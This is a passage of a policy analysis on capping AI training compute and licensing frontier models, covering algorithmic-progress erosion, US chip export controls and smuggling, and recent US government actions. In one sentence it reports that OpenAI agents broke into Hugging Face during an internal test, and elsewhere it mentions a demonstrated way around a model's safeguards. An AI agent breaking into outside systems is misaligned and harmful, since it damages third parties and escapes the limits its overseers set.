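MIRI's treaty depends on a cap on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. A government could also adopt such a cap by itself, without a treaty organisation or a ban on research. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic. By 2025 the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Regulators favour computing power as a target because inspectors can count chips, which come from only a few makers. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory that is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Ideas and finished models are much harder to control. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips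 may need only a few of them to run.

Scher and colleagues use computing power as a proxy for danger because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The proxy becomes less reliable as training methods change.

### Thresholds in force and proposed caps

Existing laws impose duties on developers of models trained with large amounts of computing power, but don't forbid the training. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later rounds of training as well as the original one. New York's law uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. These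 duties cost a frontier developer little compared with the training run, so it has little reason to keep a model just below the threshold.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early draft of a treaty capping the computing power used to train AI. Members would ban systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. They would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expects to fall as methods improve. The ban would cover using such systems as well as developing them, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4 if outside estimates of its training compute are right.

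*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would build the limit into the hardware. Chips would block runs above the limit, registries would record who held the chips, and governments could set production quotas. Much of this hardware does not exist yet.

MIRI's draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but it lets people keep using older models that exceeded the limit. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 of these, and many had published weights that no government could recall. The draft therefore sets a lower cap on training them further.

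| Rule or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
| California, and New York from 2027 | 10²⁶ | Safety and reporting duties |
| Miotti | 10²¹ | Regulation |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Compute Pause Button | Not fixed; 10²⁵ is one example | Chips or officials stop the run |
| MIRI | 10²² | Inspectors must approve the run |
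| MIRI | 10²³ | Ban on further training of older models |
| MIRI | 10²⁴ | Ban on new models |

### Why a fixed cap loosens

Suppose that better methods and data divide the computing power needed for a given level of capability by *g* every year. After *t* years, a run at the cap produces a model as good as one that would have needed *g*ᵗ times as much computing power when the cap began. The capped run therefore matches one 100 times larger after

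*t* = ln 100 / ln *g* years.

If *g* is 3, this takes 4.2 years. If *g* is 10, it takes two.

Nobody knows *g* precisely. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), the analyst Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates and found that their margins of error ranged from 1.1 to 300. Estimating *g* is hard because companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used, and a test that distinguishes this year's models is often too easy for next year's. Ho's best guess was 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50.

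Other estimates measure slightly different things. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied how fast the price of running a model of a given quality had fallen. After accounting for cheaper hardware and competition, it attributed about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least computing power used to train a model to each level of capability, and found that it halved about every two months.

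| Estimate | *g* | Years until a capped run matches one 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 | 6.6 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50 | 1.2 |
| MIRI | 60 | 1.1 |

All these figures come from years in which training runs were growing, and a cap would stop that growth. This matters because some methods save more computing power in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. In small experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers were making their training runs about four times larger each year, so the growing savings from one idea looked like a steady supply of new ideas. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent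 Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without larger runs.

If that is right, *g* would fall under a cap. The experiments imply a gain of only about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, so the 100-fold erosion would take almost six years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate assumes the pattern continues across another five powers of ten.

Ho thinks better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. Some of that data comes from stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation (training a model to copy a stronger one), kept 97 per cent of a larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the compute used to train it. MIRI's figure probably includes a lot of such copying. A cap would leave followers with no new stronger models to copy, though they could still learn from the dozens of older ones above the limit.

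A cap would probably lose most of its effect in two to six years, and the shorter figure is more likely if AI systems take over much of the research. The loss could also be sudden. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

A cap on computing power pushes researchers towards methods that need fewer chips, as export controls did in China, and so speeds up the progress that defeats it. This is why MIRI would ban research into such methods too. Much of this progress would happen under any rules, so a cap undermines itself only through the extra progress it causes.

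### Computing power used outside the main training run

Developers have already moved some of their computing away from pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more effort into training a smaller model after pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began improving almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before they answer. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the speedup, but it is good evidence that larger pretraining runs are not the only way to improve models. A cap can cover reinforcement learning if it counts all training, as MIRI's does.

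Computing power used to run a model is harder to cover. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. A model trained just under the cap could therefore become dangerous if its owner ran it for longer or ran many copies together. Barnett thinks the most dangerous uses might need so many chips that only monitored data centres could support them. That would help inspectors find these uses, but they would still need a rule for deciding which to stop, and a training cap doesn't include one.

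Developers may also spread one training run over many sites. Large companies already link their own data centres to do this, and smaller groups have done it over the internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents. By the standard rule of thumb, that run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, a sixteenth of MIRI's cap. Frontier runs were more than a thousand times larger than Prime Intellect's.

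Distributed training makes breaches of a cap harder to detect, since none of the sites has to be large. It does not reduce the total computing power a model needs, so it does not defeat a cap in principle. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size threshold for monitoring, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Each measure would put more ordinary computer owners under surveillance.

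### What happened to American chip controls

The American restriction on selling AI chips to China is the closest any government has come to enforcing a compute cap. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and data-exchange speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which exchanged data just slowly enough to avoid the licence requirement. Shipyards had done much the same when they built cruisers up to the Washington Treaty's limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said it trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The training run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times MIRI's proposed cap.

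A year later the government rewrote the rule so that slower data exchange no longer exempted a chip. It also extended controls on chip-making equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. Nvidia responded with the H20, which met the new limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

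Other gaps concerned where the chips were and who owned them. The Biden administration had written a rule requiring licences to export AI chips to much of the world. In May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it would withdraw it (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS to rescind rule on export controls for AI chips*). Chinese companies may then have obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year later, BIS told exporters that sales to such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). But Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the guidance let "bona fide" data centre operators keep using the chips they had, and did not define "bona fide".

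Meanwhile the United States was loosening the main restriction. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming it would refuse such licences and began judging applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing of the chips and proof that American buyers have enough of them.

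Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, because the law covered selling chips but not using them remotely. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia. BIS (2026) issued a rule against this in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres abroad now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Most buyers of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, although American-owned companies there can be exempt.

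Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China at about the same time, even though it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Congress was about to question the company's chief executive about smuggling. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia then promised to make companies that rent out its chips check their users' identities and locations.

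### How many chips got through

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the total much higher. It found that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, that is around a million chips. SemiAnalysis's estimate is based on its own data and may be far from the true total.

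China has also been building its own chip industry. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into chips and AI, and that its main programmes began before the American controls. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes is only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls, but it isn't alone in thinking that they hurt China. It quotes a Chinese executive who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". The controls probably gave Chinese chip makers more loyal customers, as high rubber prices helped Dutch growers, but so far the Chinese firms have made few chips compared with Nvidia.

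Evasion and redesign weakened the controls without making them useless. The government closed the gap for redesigned chips after a year and the gap for rented chips after four. American officials did the most deliberate loosening, under pressure from a company that was losing sales and a president who wanted a trade deal. The government also receives a share of the proceeds, which gives it a financial reason to keep the sales going.

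A worldwide cap would be harder to enforce than these controls, because it fails if anyone completes a single training run above the limit. The controls succeed if China ends up with far fewer chips than the United States, which may happen even with a million smuggled chips. By the figures in MIRI's draft, 10,000 H100 chips, or 1 per cent of a million, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. The smuggled chips probably have many owners who could not easily combine them, but a cap would have to rely on that difficulty.

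### The time a leaky cap buys

Defenders of caps can also use the erosion formula, because the time it takes for a cap to stop blocking a dangerous model is the delay the cap achieves. Suppose such a model would need 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and the cap is 10²⁴. A large company that could otherwise build it now would have to wait until methods were 100 times as efficient, which takes two years if *g* is 10 and 4.2 years if *g* is 3.

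Leaks shorten the delay but do not cancel it. For a cap set *R* times below the dangerous level, and a secret project that manages to exceed the cap by a factor *k*, the delay is

ln(*R*/*k*) / ln *g* years.

A project that reached ten times the cap would halve the delay, to one year or 2.1 years. It would also pay more for its chips and have trouble hiring researchers without attracting attention. This is a good argument for a temporary cap. Chip controls seem to have similarly slowed Chinese laboratories without stopping them.

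Barnett also argues for acting early, because governments may never find all the chips once they have spread to many unrecorded owners, and nobody can reverse a discovery that makes training cheaper. Tracking chips now costs little and keeps a later cap possible.

But progress held back by a cap can arrive all at once when the cap ends. Suppose governments hold the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP for three years while methods improve threefold each year, and then abandon it. A run at 10²⁶ FLOP would then be equivalent to one at 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, and the effective computing power behind the best models would jump by a factor of 100 almost at once. The delay is useful only if people use it to prepare for that jump, or if governments raise the cap in steps.

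### Who loses and how they could escape

Chip makers would lose less from a cap on training than from a cap on chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, and much of what they use goes to serving customers. Nvidia could still sell chips for running models, but its sales would suffer if models stopped improving, because its customers buy so many chips partly in expectation of better models. Its response to export controls suggests that it would design products the rules permit and lobby to change the rules.

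MIRI's draft would forbid late entrants to train at the scale their established rivals had already used, while those rivals went on selling the resulting models. The late entrants would have a strong case for an exemption. Their grievance would fade if the cap stayed fixed, because models trained under it would catch up with the older ones as efficiency improved, but it would last if the cap fell.

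Countries with spare electricity, such as the Gulf states, could offer data centres to companies that wanted to leave places where the cap applied. A country would lose that business by joining the agreement, and could charge more for it by staying out as the cap tightened elsewhere. Countries that stayed out would still need chips from a handful of makers. The November rule shows how the United States can use this dependence, but it also gives the five countries it covers a reason to look for Chinese suppliers.

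A company with unusually good methods might welcome a fixed cap, because rivals could no longer beat it by spending more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a cap could greatly benefit a smaller company with better methods. That company would then keep its methods secret and oppose any lowering of the cap. Regulators would have trouble knowing how dangerous a training run under the cap had become, because the company best able to tell them would benefit from not doing so.

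A fixed cap restricts companies less over time, so each year they would have less reason to break it or campaign against it. It might stay in force for decades after it had stopped preventing anything. In the terms of the stability test, the rule would outlast its purpose. Compute-share rules inside companies would weaken similarly as the companies bought more chips.

### What could replace a fixed cap

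Governments could lower the cap as methods improved. To hold capability steady, they would have to divide the cap by *g* every year. With a tenfold annual gain, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in two years. Sixteen H100s can complete a run of that size in a week, and MIRI's draft leaves clusters that small unmonitored.

A falling cap also undermines itself by making cheating more rewarding. Suppose a country has enough chips for a training run 100 times the limit and adds no more. Under a fixed cap, that ratio stays at 100. If the cap falls tenfold each year, the ratio reaches 10,000 after two years, even though the country has complied throughout. A falling cap would need a matching cut in chips or a successful ban on research to last more than a few years.

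A limit on total chip holdings would avoid the argument over what counts as training. It would restrict experiments, reinforcement learning and long runs of finished models, and inspectors would only need to count chips. It would have to include rented chips, because much of the world's computing power is outside the leading laboratories. It would also hurt nearly everyone in the industry, since companies earn their revenue by running models on the same chips. Chip makers, cloud companies and customers would all oppose it from the start. More efficient methods would weaken this limit too, but a country that broke it would start with far fewer chips.

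Limits on measured capability would address the danger itself, and developers could not evade them by using more efficient methods. But regulators can test a model only after the developer has at least partly trained it, and by then a dangerous model already exists and is easy to copy. The result also depends on how much computing power the testers allow, as AISI found, so a developer could pass by arguing for a test that allows little of it.

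Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest combining a compute limit with test scores. The legal limit would remain a number of FLOP, but regulators would lower it whenever a model reached a given score with less training compute than any before it. Regulators would then know when to act, and companies would have a clear rule to follow in the meantime. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. It can easily use that power to adjust reporting duties, but if it tried to ban a product that was legal the year before, every affected company would lobby against the change.

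A fixed cap would most likely give way to a weaker rule. As permitted models became powerful, governments would come under pressure to raise the limit for trusted developers and ask for tests and reports in return. The cap would then become a threshold for added obligations, like those Europe and California already have. Chip makers could sell freely and leading developers could build what they liked once they met the requirements, so neither would gain much by opposing the rule. A stricter outcome would need the United States and China to agree to limit chips as well as training, while there are still few enough chip owners to count.

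## Licences for building and releasing advanced AI

A licence for AI would require developers to get approval for powerful models, much as companies must before selling a new drug or airliner. A pause or a compute cap forbids certain work altogether, whereas a licence lets a developer carry on once it has satisfied an official or a tester, so fewer people strongly oppose licensing at the start. But the largest companies may influence the rules to keep out rivals, and the companies hurt by the rules may find ways around them.

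### Designs for a licence

OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proposals within eight days of each other in June 2026. Anthropic's proposal, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, takes as its model the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

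Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint relies on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, which would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and its response to them, and remain liable for severe harm. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

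This deadline rule weakens evaluation most when the regulator is busiest. If CAISI could evaluate 12 models a year and developers submitted 18, a third would be released unevaluated, and a company could add to the backlog by submitting more versions. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. A draft bill in the House implies a budget for CAISI of about $100 million a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on computing in a day if Epoch AI's estimate is right. Khan expects CAISI to have more trouble hiring experts, whom the companies also want, than paying for computing.

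*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. Below that level, developers would need a licence for any model above a certain size, and could deploy it only after making a valid case that it was safe. National regulators, independent of politicians, could stop training runs, revoke licences and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, they could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

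| Plan | When a company needs a check | Who checks | Who can stop the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Before release | A public agency or authorised private testers | The government |
| OpenAI | Before release | CAISI | Nobody |
| *A Narrow Path* | Before training and before release | A national regulator | The regulator |

A licence that applies only at release would miss dangers that arise earlier. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an internal test, and a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. *A Narrow Path* covers internal testing and development, but it also gives companies much more to resist.

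### The White House chooses voluntary rules

The Trump administration has so far rejected a formal licence. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, states that this scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing that version after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Some in the industry wanted only 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

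The government kept the details of the voluntary reviews confidential. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the details (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without them, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat all developers alike.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems worked as intended, and to work to keep their AI from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised internal controls and board oversight. Trump compared the agreement to a constitution. Basu (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution"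 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to a schedule:

- By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor. The companies would also publish a plan for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to CFi.CN's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026).
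- By 31 January 2027, they would set minimum standards for their internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also gives a January date for board reviews.

The companies would thus hire auditors a month before agreeing on the standards to audit against. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that missed a deadline would face no penalty. Because the Accord requires so little of its signatories, they have hardly any reason to leave it. The Accord could matter more later, since the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

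### The order that took two models offline

Ten days after the executive order disclaimed any licence, the government used something very like one. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the order had not explicitly required a worldwide shutdown.

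Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein's (2026) *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* quotes Sacks as blaming a flaw serious enough to make a cyberweapon work, which he said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model over. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found the flaw. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Outsiders cannot say who was right without the test results, but the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

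The government relied on export law. Officials can tell a single company by letter, without public notice, that it needs a licence for a particular export, and they had often done this with chips. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the law covers this case. Customers receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government's letter also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country.

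The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The settlement described in Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* looks much like a private licence. Anthropic promised to let federal officials test future frontier models before release and to assign staff to keep its models in line with government priorities. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors would not have liked officials being able to switch off its best products.

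American officials can therefore already stop the release of a closed model within hours, at least until a court rules otherwise. They issued the order without a published standard or a hearing. A few days earlier, Amodei had asked for a blocking power that relied on third-party testing and had protections against arbitrary decisions, but the one used against his company had neither.

Officials who use a power this way may also weaken it. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order showed other countries that relying on American models was risky, and gave them a reason to develop their own. R Street generally opposes heavy regulation, and its argument is a prediction. But if it is right, each arbitrary order will send more customers to models that the US government cannot switch off.

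### Who would write the test

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few firms, which will spend heavily to get it, while it costs each customer so little that customers rarely organise against it. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

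That example matters for Amodei's proposal because an AI regulator could start by checking safety, as the FAA does for aircraft, and end up deciding who can compete, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did for airlines.

Critics accuse the leading developers of wanting this. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI devise its tests with the companies it measures, using data they supply. Khan warns that whoever defines the benchmark for dangerous AI decides what the law means in practice. CAISI would also have to hire people from the companies, who might hope to return, and companies would choose and pay their own auditors. After the June order, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score attacks on safeguards. Amazon, which reportedly found the flaw, is a major investor in Anthropic.

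A licence can favour large companies even if nobody intends it to. The delay can easily cost a newcomer more than the review itself. Suppose a review costs $5 million and takes three months. For a company that has spent $500 million on training, the review adds 1 per cent to that cost, and the company keeps selling its older model while it waits. For a new company that has spent $50 million, the review adds 10 per cent. If the new company has no other product and spends $10 million a month on staff and chips, the wait costs it a further $30 million.

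The companies answer that they want rules only for the most capable systems. OpenAI promises in its blueprint to spare startups and to avoid writing the industry's present structure into law, and Amodei's compute threshold would exempt smaller developers. Khan objects that OpenAI left its threshold undefined and did not settle who would pay. The industry's lobbying for a shorter federal review is only weak evidence that it doesn't want regulation as a barrier to entry, because a voluntary review would have delayed the leading companies without keeping anyone else out.

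Capture can also make a test too lenient, so a licence might be hard for a newcomer to get but easy for an established company to keep. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators in different countries can correct some of each other's mistakes, though. After the second crash, China, the European Union and others grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

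### Moving the law or delaying it

An American company that dislikes a state's law can ask Congress to pre-empt (override) it. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The administration tried again in December with an executive order on pre-emption. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes that order as related to the order of June 2026. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would temporarily pre-empt some state laws.

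A single national rule has advantages because a model released in one state reaches all the others. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the common parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, add a role for CAISI, and then pre-empt state laws on the same risks. The order of these steps matters because Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to develop tests for loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Khan points out that if pre-emption came first, the old rules would be gone before the new ones worked. Companies would have little reason to help finish the new rules.

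In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year delay to parts of the AI Act. That November the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices could wait until August 2028. The Commission left the duties on the largest general-purpose models in place.

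The companies had a fair argument for delay, because the technical standards that would tell them how to comply were late. An AI licence is likely to run into the same problem. Four years after a 2022 law on cyber incidents, American officials still had not settled which incidents companies had to report. If a legislature sets a deadline before anyone knows how to run the required test, opponents have a good reason to ask for a later deadline.

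### Models that nobody can recall

The licence Amodei proposes would let a government reverse a model's release, as the June order briefly did. This works for a closed model, because its developer runs it and can switch it off, but not for a model whose weights are already public.

The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, but the Chinese models' poor results on harder tests a year later suggest the lag may have grown. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. By early December, the model led the open-weight models on one independent ranking, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

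Moonshot had taken one precaution that still works after a model is published, which was to remove material on cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That was still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent, so a regulator that set a fixed limit on hacking ability might well have refused the model a licence. But Moonshot would not have needed an American or European licence to publish it.

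A government could still use licences to control a model after its release. Few businesses own the hardware to run the largest models well, so most would rent access from a cloud company, and officials could forbid cloud companies to host unlicensed models. Officials could also order sharing platforms to remove the files. These measures would keep an unlicensed model out of ordinary commerce, but the users who worry officials most, such as criminal groups and hostile states, could still get a copy elsewhere and run it on a few machines.

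Open-weight models also limit how long a licensing review can take. If they trail a licensed company's models by six months and the review takes two, the company's market lead shrinks to four months. If the lag and the review are both three months, the lead disappears, and the company has a strong argument for abolishing the licence. The review would also delay open-weight developers if they relied on distilling the company's model.

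Testing a new closed model under a licence could still give officials some warning of what anyone may be able to do with an open-weight model a few months later. Anthropic gave Mythos to a limited group of users before it offered Fable to the public, and the June executive order provides for early access to help protect critical infrastructure. If hospitals and banks can fix their software during those months, the licence will have helped, even though it cannot stop the open-weight model from being released.

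### Licences in China

China already requires something close to a licence. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, who pay close attention to political content. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters.

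China's draft export rules would require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, app or programming interface. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler treatment, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). One stated aim is to prevent misuse. But a company that could not install its model in a foreign data centre could still run it for the same customers from China, or perhaps publish the weights. The rules seem better suited to keeping valuable technology in China than to preventing misuse.

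An international licence like the one in *A Narrow Path* would need Chinese regulators who could refuse a company their own government wanted to succeed, and they may not have that freedom. Chinese agencies tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns that follow the Communist Party's priorities, and local officials gain from growth and prestige. During the campaign against smog that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They changed only after Beijing sent inspectors who bypassed them. A city with a celebrated AI company could protect it in the same way.

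China's civil nuclear industry is a better model. Its regulators also answer to the Party, but they are technically competent, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of the country's facilities. A treaty could require competent regulators and outside inspection instead of independent regulators. The same terms would have to apply to the United States, where the defence secretary celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon.

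### Ships that changed their flags

Shipowners faced a similar choice between complying with a country's rules and moving to another jurisdiction. A ship must be registered in a country, which sets and enforces many of the rules on board. From the 1920s, American owners moved ships to Panama's register to escape American labour rules and, on passenger ships, the ban on alcohol. Liberia opened a register in 1948, and within two decades it had the largest merchant fleet in the world. Sailors and unions called these "flags of convenience". The registers earned fees from each ship, so a country that enforced its rules strictly could lose business to one that did not.

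In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. France could not make Liberia regulate its ships more strictly, but it could inspect the ships that came to French ports. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called. Since 2011 they have aimed to inspect every ship that visits the region, from about twice a year for the riskiest to every two or three years for the safest. Inspectors apply the same international rules even if a ship's flag state never accepted them, and can detain a ship until its owner repairs it.

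The ports also publish each flag's record and inspect ships from the worst registers more often. Ships on a careless register now lose time to inspections, so the registers have a reason to compete on quality. Many owners still register their ships abroad, but the ports have made their choice of register matter less. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's shipping capacity, and the last two have earned places on the European list of well-performing flags.

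This worked because ships have to enter ports to make money. But hundreds of old tankers carrying sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil avoid European ports, and many have doubtful insurance or false registration. A closed AI model resembles an ordinary ship, because its developer wants paying customers in rich countries whose governments can demand a test. People in those countries can use an open-weight model even if its developer sells nothing there.

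### How the pressure on a licence changes

A licence required at release would somewhat delay and restrict the largest developers, but it would burden startups near the threshold and open-weight developers more. Large firms can respond most easily by shaping the tests, and open-weight developers by publishing from another country. A company can also withhold a product until voters complain, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept a new model out of Europe and blamed unpredictable regulation.

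Some of these pressures would weaken with time. A company that has built a compliance department and won several approvals has an advantage over its rivals, and will defend the licensing system that created it. Auditors and testers would support the system too. In Greif and Laitin's terms, a release licence would probably reinforce itself, but it might not remain an effective safety measure. The regulator could survive for decades while its tests became easier for the companies that helped write them.

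A licence would undermine itself if reviews took nearly as long as open-weight developers needed to catch up. Each delay would then move customers to unlicensed models, and the licensed companies would join the campaign for repeal. Faster progress would make this more likely, because the same testers would have more models to examine. Amodei complains in the same essay that drugs take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory system and that AI-designed ones will overload it. An AI regulator would face a similar rush with less experience than drug regulators have.

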